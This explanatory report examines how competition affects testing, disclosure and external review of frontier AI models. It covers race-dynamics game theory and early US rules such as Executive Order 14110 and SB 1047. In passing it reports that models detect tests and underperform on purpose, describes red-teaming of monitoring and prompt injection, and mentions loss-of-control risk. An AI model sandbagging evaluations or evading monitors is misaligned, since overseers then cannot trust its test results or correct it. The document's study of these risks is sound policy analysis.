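# Competitive pressure and scrutiny requirements for frontier AI development

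## What it means to scrutinise a frontier AI system

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Developers use these models to write software and speed up their own research, and they sell access to the public. Governments disagree about how closely anyone else should examine the models before they are used or sold. A scrutiny requirement is any demand that a developer test a model, disclose what it knows about it, or let outsiders examine it. Some requirements are voluntary, while others are binding, meaning that a breach can lead to a legal penalty or order. Critics of binding requirements, especially in the United States, often object that strict testing would slow a country's own developers and let a rival take the lead.

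### Which models count, and who builds them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of AI companies, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Every model therefore leaves the frontier eventually as others overtake it. The paper uses capability because it bears most directly on risk. Lawmakers usually prefer a compute threshold, which is easier to measure. Under such a threshold, a rule applies to models whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). This measure has become less reliable because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out, developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer each time it answers, and the training total doesn't include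 that computation.

Few organisations can afford to compete. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and say training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The leaders include the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a regularly updated collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

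Chinese developers still matter because they follow closely and release much of their work as open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap depends on the skill, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a longer lag in hacking ability. All of these lags are well within the one-year line.

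### One model, from training to release

Suppose an American company has just finished training a model called Alder. For weeks or months, tens of thousands of specialised chips adjusted its weights using a very large body of text and images. Staff then refined it by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. The company will first use Alder internally, which is called internal deployment, and later release it to customers.

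Alder can face five degrees of scrutiny. In internal testing, the people who built the model look for dangerous abilities and report to their managers. Disclosure means the company tells the public or a government about the model's risks, tests, safeguards or incidents. In an external review, people the company does not employ examine the model or the company's safety claims. Government access lets a state's own specialists do the same. Blocking power is the legal authority to stop a model's release or use. The table shows what each would involve for Alder.

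| Degree of scrutiny | When training ends | During internal deployment | At release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own tests | Staff probe for dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or hacking | Staff monitor Alder's work and try to make it slip past the monitors | Staff test the finished product, with its filters and tools attached |
| Disclosure | The company reports that Alder exists and how it scored | The company reports which tasks Alder does, how long it runs unsupervised and who may use it | The company publishes risks, results and safeguards, and later reports incidents |
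| External review | Reviewers inspect training records and repeat key tests | Reviewers attack the monitoring and interview staff | Reviewers compare the published claims with the evidence |
| Government access | State specialists test Alder before any customer sees it | State specialists receive regular risk reports or inspect the systems | State specialists test the final safeguards |
| Blocking power | An authority can forbid any use until the company fixes a fault | An authority can restrict Alder's tasks or order a shutdown | An authority can delay or refuse release |

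A company's own staff know the most about its system, but they also have the most to lose from a bad test result. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Honest testers also face a technical problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models now detect more often when they are being tested, and that some have performed below their ability in experiments.

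Outsiders have less of that conflict of interest, but what they can conclude depends on what they can see. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. Reviewers at the lowest level take much of what the company tells them on trust and draw conclusions mainly about one system, while reviewers at the highest could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible, and the best current practice is at the lowest level.

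Governments mostly test frontier AI systems by agreement with the developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have repeatedly been involved in such testing. Older industries face much more scrutiny. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and that drug companies must send regulators their trial protocols before and during testing.

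### Why the release date is an imperfect checkpoint

Release is the usual time for a decision about an AI system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats it as the point where the results of risk evaluation inform that decision, but notes that the most advanced systems are often used internally first. Release is an attractive point for the decision because there is a set date, a finished product and a public that will notice faults.

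By that date Alder may have been in use for months. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, and they find that it differs from public use in ways that mostly increase the risk. Employees often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may also have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs, which customers' chatbots do not have. Customers, journalists and independent researchers see none of this, so a regulator learns only what the company chooses to report. And because the company uses such a model to build the next one, a hidden fault could pass into its successors before anyone outside the company has seen the original.

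*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". The paper recommends that developers answer specific questions about such use, including what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, whether the model runs without steering for seconds or for days, and whether anyone has tried to train it to fool its monitors. It also recommends that companies report benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

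For open-weight models, the difficulty comes after release. If Alder stays on the company's own servers, the company can repair it for every user at once or withdraw it. Bengio and colleagues write that nobody can recall the weights once they are public. A hosting site can delete its copy, but others survive elsewhere, and a determined user can remove the safeguards with further training. An authority with the power to block an open-weight model can therefore use that power effectively only before release.

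Even a well-timed audit becomes outdated, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may mislead within days or weeks. They propose combining periodic deep reviews with automatic monitoring and fresh reviews after major changes. This is sounder than a single inspection but more expensive, which raises the question of which companies can afford it.

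### The case against testing in a race, and the replies

One competitive argument against scrutiny is that it delays releases. A company that holds a model back for extra tests may lose customers to a less careful one, and a country whose companies all wait may fall behind one whose companies do not. On Raschka's figures, a compulsory three-month review binding only American developers would last about as long as the best open-weight Chinese model needs to catch up. Scrutiny can also expose secrets. Charnock and colleagues, who favour disclosure, concede that a report on how a company divides its computing power could reveal a new training run and push competitors to speed up.

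The hardest part of the argument to answer is that the rules do not bind every rival. In January 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, complained that an earlier executive order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, went further. It described slowing everyone else down as China's "net advantage", since China is behind in both models and chips (NIPP, 2026), which implies that cautious American rules would help China.

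Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that the argument holds only if the lead lasts, the rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment removes.

As evidence that leads don't last, Abiri cites a popular ranking of chatbots in which the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, likewise describes a contest with no finish line, in which digital capabilities spread faster than weapons once did. These arguments are persuasive that rivals will match any single advance, but less persuasive that the overall lead will disappear. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag of open-weight models at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag persists because the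 leaders keep advancing while the followers catch up. A defender of speed can fairly answer that a standing lead of a few months is worth protecting.

How much scrutiny would reduce the lead is a separate question, because part of the followers' capability comes from the leaders. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capability from what it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). They ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Nobody has a firm answer, but the derived share is probably not small, since Epoch AI estimates, with wide uncertainty, that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total computing power through 2025. If rivals copy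 what leaks, a review that finds a security flaw at a company protects the lead, and Brundage and colleagues include model theft among the risks that auditors should examine.

The evidence that rules need not cause much delay is weaker. Abiri cites a British scheme that let financial firms test products under a regulator's supervision and cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. Firms that completed it successfully attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, although the scheme may simply have selected stronger firms. Most of Abiri's other examples come from cars, medicines and environmental law. They show that a regulator with clear steps and fixed deadlines can be quick, but they don't show that testing a new kind of system for a poorly understood danger would be.

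Tests can also save a company from an expensive mistake. Brundage and colleagues report that CAISI and UK AISI found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. Credible audits also help buyers, such as banks and hospitals, that cannot judge a model themselves. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* likewise argues that a nation's power comes from using AI throughout its economy, which requires public trust, and that China may already be years ahead there. To protect secrets, Charnock and colleagues would publish only summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted reviewers under confidentiality agreements. Companies already share sensitive material with financial auditors and prospective buyers on similar terms, though the risk of theft grows with each additional holder of a secret.

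None of these replies fully resolves the problem of a rival that the rules don't bind. Within one country, a rule that covers every developer removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful, which is why Brundage and colleagues worry about audits that only responsible companies accept. No authority can impose such a rule across countries. Chinese developers do face security assessments before offering services to the public, but separate national rules don't amount to an agreement between countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how competitive pressure might lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse. Theorists have built formal models of that pressure since 2013.

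### Risks that nobody can yet measure

Much of the dispute concerns unexplained risk, a possible harm that neither the developer nor a reviewer can yet account for, confirm or rule out. Suppose Alder's testers want to know whether the model could help a person without scientific training make a biological weapon. They cannot run the real experiment, but they can ask the model expert questions and grade its answers. The answers are good enough to cause worry but don't establish whether the model could help such a person. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out through testing that their models would give novices meaningful help, and released them with additional safeguards.

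Prompt injection, unlike the weapons question, is a known hazard whose rate can be measured. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI system reading it will obey them. Testers can launch the attack many times and count the successes, and the rates that developers report have fallen but remain fairly high. A regulator could set a ceiling for such a rate, and an insurer could price the risk. Bengio and colleagues contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet numerical reliability standards; computer scientists cannot yet give comparable assurances about a model's behaviour.

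That puts scrutiny at a disadvantage in any argument about speed. The company can state the delay and lost sales that another month of testing would cause, while the testers cannot say how much danger it would remove, or whether it would resolve the question at all. The decision then depends heavily on who carries the burden of proof. The same test results would allow Alder's release if an authority must show that it is dangerous before blocking it, but would prevent release if the company must first show that it is safe.

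## Models of an AI race and what they imply for safety, 2013 to 2026

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the competitive argument against caution with a few variables. In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and precautions slow a team down. Later theorists have extended or challenged it.

Each team has a fixed capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first and wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. After a disaster, everyone gets 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no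 team can gain by changing only its own.

### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ, and suppose the leader picks safety level s. A rival that stays behind can expect (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s. To overtake, the rival must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then just under s − Δ. Overtaking doesn't pay if

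s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level at which it still wins, s = min(1, Δ/e). The rival chooses (1 − e) times that level, at which it almost ties with the leader.

A leader that is far enough ahead can therefore be completely safe and still win, while one with a narrow lead has to take risks to stay ahead. This is a reasonable argument for protecting a national lead, provided the leader uses that lead to make development safer.

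With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 60%.

### Adding a safety floor

A safety floor is a minimum safety level that a team must meet. The illustration of safety floors that follows is this report's own. It uses the equations of Armstrong and colleagues, who do not examine regulation.

If only the leader has a safety floor, set at 0.5, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning this way is worth about 0.3 to the rival, while staying behind is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it overtakes. The floor prevents the leader from cutting its own safety in response, and the probability of disaster rises to 70%. If the leader's floor is 0.8, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.6, which is better than the 0.4 it would get from staying behind. It overtakes again, but the probability of disaster is 40%.

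A safety floor for both teams limits how far the rival can undercut the leader. The leader can raise its own safety to 0.7 and still win if the shared floor is 0.5, and almost to 1 if the floor is 0.8.

| Rule | Leader's safety | Rival's safety | Winner | Probability of disaster | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.4 | 0.2 | Leader | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
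| 0.5, leader only | 0.5 | 0.3 | Rival | 70% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.8, leader only | 0.8 | 0.6 | Rival | 40% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.5, both teams | 0.7 | 0.5 | Leader | 30% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 0.8, both teams | 1.0 | 0.8 | Leader | about 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The competitive argument is partly right here. Any safety floor above 0.4 that applies only to the leader lets the rival win, and a floor between 0.4 and 0.6 also makes disaster more likely than having no rule. Above 0.6, a one-sided rule makes disaster less likely, because the rival has no reason to cut safety more than it needs to win. The leader's payoff is still lower than with no rule unless its floor is 1, where the payoff returns to 0.40.

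Shared floors leave both teams better off than no rule. The reduction in risk comes entirely from the rival's floor. A floor of 0.5 on the rival alone would also bring the risk down to 30%, since the leader cuts corners only because the rival might undercut it. But the rival has a reason to cheat, because once the leader has settled at 0.7, a rival that secretly drops just under 0.5 wins the race and raises its payoff from 0.35 to about 0.5. Proposals for agreed international checks matter to this argument because a promise is not enough to prevent such cheating.

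The directions of these effects deserve more attention than the percentages, because the model leaves out a great deal. Nobody knows how to convert a three-month lead into a value of Δ. Every unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount, so the equations cannot represent a review that stops a rival from stealing a team's AI model. Teams know their exact safety level, whereas real testers often face unexplained risks. The race has a single finish line, and luck plays no part in who reaches it. The payoffs count only the teams, although a disaster could harm many other people. Armstrong and colleagues suggest adding unequal enmity, uncertain capabilities and a race that unfolds over time.

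### Hostility, numbers and knowledge

With the same lead of 0.2, raising enmity (e) from 0.25 to 1 raises the risk from 20% to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

To study how information affects risk, each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the model's formulas give a risk of zero when no team knows any capability, including its own, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when every team knows all of them. With five teams, the figures are 60%, 67% and 67%.

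A team with no information can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or only add danger. The danger comes from close contests when capabilities are public, and from weak teams when they are private. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, so extra teams can reduce the risk under private information when μ is high. When enmity and μ are both low, public information can be safer than private information.

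*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer result that agrees with earlier work on the effect of adding developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

The 2013 result on information weakens the case for disclosure, since a rule that reveals how close the contenders are could make them less careful. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that this result depends heavily on the assumption that the best performer always wins. In the paper's model, the weaker performer sometimes wins, and a parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how often. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins 73% of the time at m = 5 and 98% of the time at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the equations reproduce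 the 2013 results exactly.

When luck affects who wins, cutting corners is less attractive because it no longer guarantees victory. In the worked example, a one-sided floor would then lower the leader's odds of winning but not eliminate them. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main numerical case, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, public information is safer, mainly because a team that can see it is far behind stops taking risks to catch up.

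The paper uses the Cold War to illustrate how uncertainty about a rival's progress can speed up a race. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about long-range missiles without proving that it had them, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik illustrates the opposite danger, because its launch publicly showed that the two sides were close and prompted the Americans to speed up their own satellite programme. Each example is a single case chosen to match the theory, so together they show that both mechanisms are plausible but not which is more common.

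Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that openness about capabilities is safer early in a technology's development, when progress is hard to predict, and riskier near the end. They also find that the race becomes more dangerous if the eventual loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because each side then benefits less from its own caution. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study when the trailing state uses a risky technology before anyone has learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, that state does not use the technology unless it catches up.

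### When cooperation or a rule helps

These models mostly take hostility and payoffs as given. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, ask how to change both. They treat safety as a collective action problem in which every company would prefer that all of them be careful, but each expects to gain by being less careful itself.

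Suppose a company believes that its competitor will be careful with probability p. It gets a if both are careful, b if it alone is careful, c if it alone is careless and d if both are careless. Being careful pays when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

Askell and colleagues use this inequality to identify five factors that make cooperation more likely: more trust (a higher p), a larger shared gain from care, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a larger shared loss when nobody is careful. With invented payoffs of a = 3, b = 0, c = 2 and d = 1, being careful is the better choice for a company only if it is more than 50% confident that its competitor will be careful too. Reducing the loss from being careful alone, so that b = 0.5, lowers this threshold to about 33%.

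They propose improving these conditions by correcting false beliefs about AI development, doing joint research on safety, opening more of the work to oversight, and rewarding companies that meet standards. They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from being early, don't race to the bottom, and answer that regulation, liability and customers already make carelessness expensive in established industries. Self-regulation has a mixed record. They note that the American nuclear industry's inspection body is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's scheme, perhaps because a government regulator stands behind it.

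Askell and colleagues doubt the literature's premise that being first brings an advantage, because late entrants to a market often do better than pioneers and AI development may have no finish line. They present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, in which the advantage is at least moderate.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask when a safety rule would improve on what developers would do without one. In their model, developers copy whichever strategies earn the most. An unsafe developer works v times as fast as a safe one but has probability p of a setback that eliminates its gains. In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything else.

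Two safe developers split the prize. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they get it v times as fast and each keeps its share with probability 1 − p. Safe development is therefore better for the group when 1 > v(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/v. But an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Over one encounter with each type, an unsafe developer earns three half-prizes, before adjusting for speed and risk, and a safe developer earns one. Safe development therefore spreads by itself only when 1 > 3v(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3v).

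For v = 1.5, those limits are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, developers as a group do better by taking the risk, and a rule would hold them back. Above 0.78, the danger is high enough that they are cautious without a rule. Between the two, all of them would gain from caution but competition rewards recklessness, so regulation helps. As the number of developers grows, this middle range widens until there is no longer a range in which developers are cautious without a rule. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize, safe strategies usually prevail, and Han and colleagues find that encouraging risk can even be beneficial.

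This is useful evidence against regulating every race in the same way, but weaker evidence for leaving low-risk races alone, because the model defines "social welfare" as the developers' average payoff. An extension spreads the losses from a setback among the competitors but still leaves out the public's. Counting the public's losses would lower the level of risk at which a rule is justified.

### The argument that race talk does harm

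In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) object to describing AI development as a race. They distinguish the risks of an actual race from the risks of the narrative that one is under way. The dangers they list include cutting corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also explore ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration.

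Under the formal models, such talk could be self-fulfilling. If officials hear that a rival is close behind and that losing would be ruinous, they will act as though Δ were small and e were large, and both beliefs lead to less safety. The rival sees them hurry and has reason to hurry too. The American missile build-up followed roughly this pattern, although Soviet boasting fed the mistaken belief behind it.

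Some of the people promoting the idea of an AI race also profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Donald Trump's inauguration and the next day took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America "Must Win the AI War". That doesn't make the idea false, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that the rhetoric partly reflects real changes, including competition for scarce researchers and China's declared ambition to lead. Their argument is a good reason to check claims about a rival's progress before relaxing a safety rule, but it doesn't show that the competition would end if people stopped talking about it.

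### What newer models, experiments and wargames add

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) challenges the 2013 result on information most directly. It models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both firms face a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can race or pace themselves by staying level with what safety research can handle.

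Whether firms race or hold back depends on the effective hazard, a single number summarising the danger of racing. Let α measure how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, β how strongly a rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint is impossible. If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer stable. Between these limits, both restraint and racing can sustain themselves. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they drop to 0.1 and 0.2, so restraint becomes possible at much lower levels of danger.

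In the middle range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, which makes the worry about race talk precise. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that never slows down earns 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is small, but it is enough to make the leader race.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If a firm can hide its progress until deployment, it can build a larger lead before the other responds, and in the middle range a long enough delay makes pacing unworkable. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because their teams choose once and can't react. Frontier developers watch each other for years, so the newer model seems more applicable on this point. It supports disclosing internal capabilities in particular. Fudenberg and Koh modelled profit-seeking companies but think the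 results may also apply to the United States and China.

Other recent models disagree about how far self-interest can restrain a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which countries race even though they expect a net loss, because they expect to lose more if the other side goes first. A voluntary pause fails in this region because it leaves the payoffs unchanged. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two countries to a moratorium. In its model, the stronger country may still lose, and the size of the winner's advantage can vary. A smaller or less certain advantage weakens the case for racing. Nobody has measured the payoffs that would determine which conclusion holds.

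Experiments can test how people behave under such rules. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired people in a game of at least five rounds. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5, but unsafe moves raised the player's chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect how they played. Neither prediction held. Players behaved no more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%.

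The opponent's last move was a better predictor of unsafe play. In an analysis of 338 participants, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by a factor of about 1.8. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain, because it was statistically significant in one full version of the analysis but not in another. Both findings were exploratory, made after the planned tests had failed. Everyone played under the same competitive rules, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would play without a competitor. The results fit Askell and colleagues' emphasis on trust, since players were more likely to play unsafely after their opponent did. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models given a version of the same game chose more extreme strategies than people did.

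Wargames are less controlled than experiments but more realistic. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which participants act as governments and technology companies. In the games, companies generally ended up racing each other, and they stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events across all the games.

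Unlike in the 2013 model, the endings often had no single winner, because several teams reached transformative AI at about the same time. When one bloc did pull ahead, the losing side often used military force to stop it from deploying its system. The 2013 model leaves out this danger because it assumes the loser accepts a payoff of 1 − e.

The evidence is the recollections of three facilitators, gathered through structured questioning. The designers built the game around a race and meant it to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so it can't show how likely a race is. It is more informative about what players tried once they were in one. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors, which usually happened only when a government imposed it. Even with an agreement to slow down, players struggled to trust each other, and deception was common.

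## Voluntary testing and the first attempts at binding rules in the United States, 2023 to 2024

The American government began by asking developers for voluntary commitments, and in July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight of them to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. By then President Biden had made some reporting compulsory, and California's legislature was considering a bill that went much further.

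### The White House commitments

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to red-team every major public release, attacking their own model to find its faults, and to involve outside experts. The testers would check whether the model could help with weapons, hack, control physical systems or copy itself, and whether it was biased. The companies also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, make AI-generated audio and images identifiable, and publish test results and known limitations. Finally, they committed to research social risks and develop AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

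Nobody could enforce the commitments. The White House described them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies meant them to last until regulation of the same issues came into force. The promise to test models covered only public releases, not internal deployment.

The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any yet released. A company slightly behind the leader could therefore release its most powerful model yet without having committed to test it, even though trailing developers have strong reasons to cut corners, according to the race models. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for the eight companies that joined in September, covered any model more powerful than the same company's previous best.

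### Executive Order 14110: compulsory reports, no approval

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. He based its requirements for developers on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, describes as a Cold War-era law giving presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. This meant he did not have to wait for Congress to pass a law on frontier AI.

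Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model. Until officials settled the technical details, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

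A company had to keep the government informed about its current and planned training, who owned and held the weights, and how it protected both. It also had to report red-team results and what it had done about them. Anyone with a computing cluster whose theoretical maximum was at least 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and computing power. A cluster running at that speed would reach the 10^26 threshold in about 12 days. Biden also asked for draft rules that would make American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks.

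None of this gave officials the power to approve or refuse a model's release. Section 4.2 set no pass mark and no waiting period. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote its testing guidance, a company had to report only the red-team tests it had chosen to run. A developer that found its model could help someone make a biological weapon had to report the result, but the section did not stop it from releasing the model.

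David Sacks said this order had "hamstrung" American companies. It created paperwork, and reports on weights and security are sensitive documents for a government to hold. But it could not have delayed a launch while officials reached a decision, so it is weak evidence that scrutiny makes a country lose its lead. Biden had also justified the order partly by competition, writing that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead". President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, about a year after reporting was due to begin (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

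### Bletchley, Seoul and the new institutes

Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Hughes (2023), in *UK AI Safety Summit*, reported that 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration committing them to manage AI risks together. The next day, a smaller group agreed that governments would take part in testing models before and after deployment, particularly for dangers to national security, safety and society. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and a group of American and European developers as participants, but not China or its companies.

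Britain used the summit to launch its AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI. In a statement on the website Parallel Parliament (2023), a minister called it the world's first and welcomed companies' commitments to let it test frontier models before deployment. The US government announced its own institute, now CAISI, the same week and placed it within NIST. Neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

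The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a stronger promise. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the 16 companies that signed it, including one Chinese company, Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. If a company could not keep the risk below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

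The companies would set those thresholds themselves, with advice from governments where appropriate, and then judge whether their models had crossed them. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) allowed them to change their approach if they publicly explained why, and to withhold sensitive commercial information when publishing it would do disproportionate harm. Yoshua Bengio, who was leading the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the agreement but said regulation would have to accompany it.

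Zhipu's signature mattered to the argument about rivals not bound by the rules, because a Chinese developer had accepted the same terms as its American competitors. However, the Chinese government did not join the statement in which 27 nations and the EU set out to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

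### SB 1047, duty by duty

California came closest to binding rules on frontier models in this period. At the end of August 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations (the same threshold as in Biden's order) and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

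Most of the duties concerned "critical harm". This included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included casualties or damage on that scale caused by an AI system acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

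| Duty | What the developer would have had to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Set out its tests, safeguards and conditions for a shutdown, clearly enough for an outsider to check compliance; publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full one on request | Before training |
| Security and shutdown | Protect the model from theft and misuse, and be able to halt its training and every copy under the developer's control | Before training |
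| Risk assessment | Assess whether the model could cause critical harm, add safeguards and record the tests so that others could repeat them | Before release, or before any use beyond training and evaluation |
| Limit on use and release | Hold the model back if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | At the same points |
| Outside audit | Hire an independent auditor, give it unredacted material and publish a redacted report | Every year from 2026 |
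| Statement of compliance | Have a senior executive sign an account of the risks and of how the company had checked its compliance | Within 30 days of first use or release, then every year |
| Incident reports | Tell the Attorney General about events such as stolen weights or a model acting without a user's request | Within 72 hours |

The Attorney General could sue over a breach and seek damages or an injunction. If the breach caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, that is $10 million and then $30 million. The bill also protected employees who reported violations or unreasonable risks, and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who used enough computing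 power to train a covered model.

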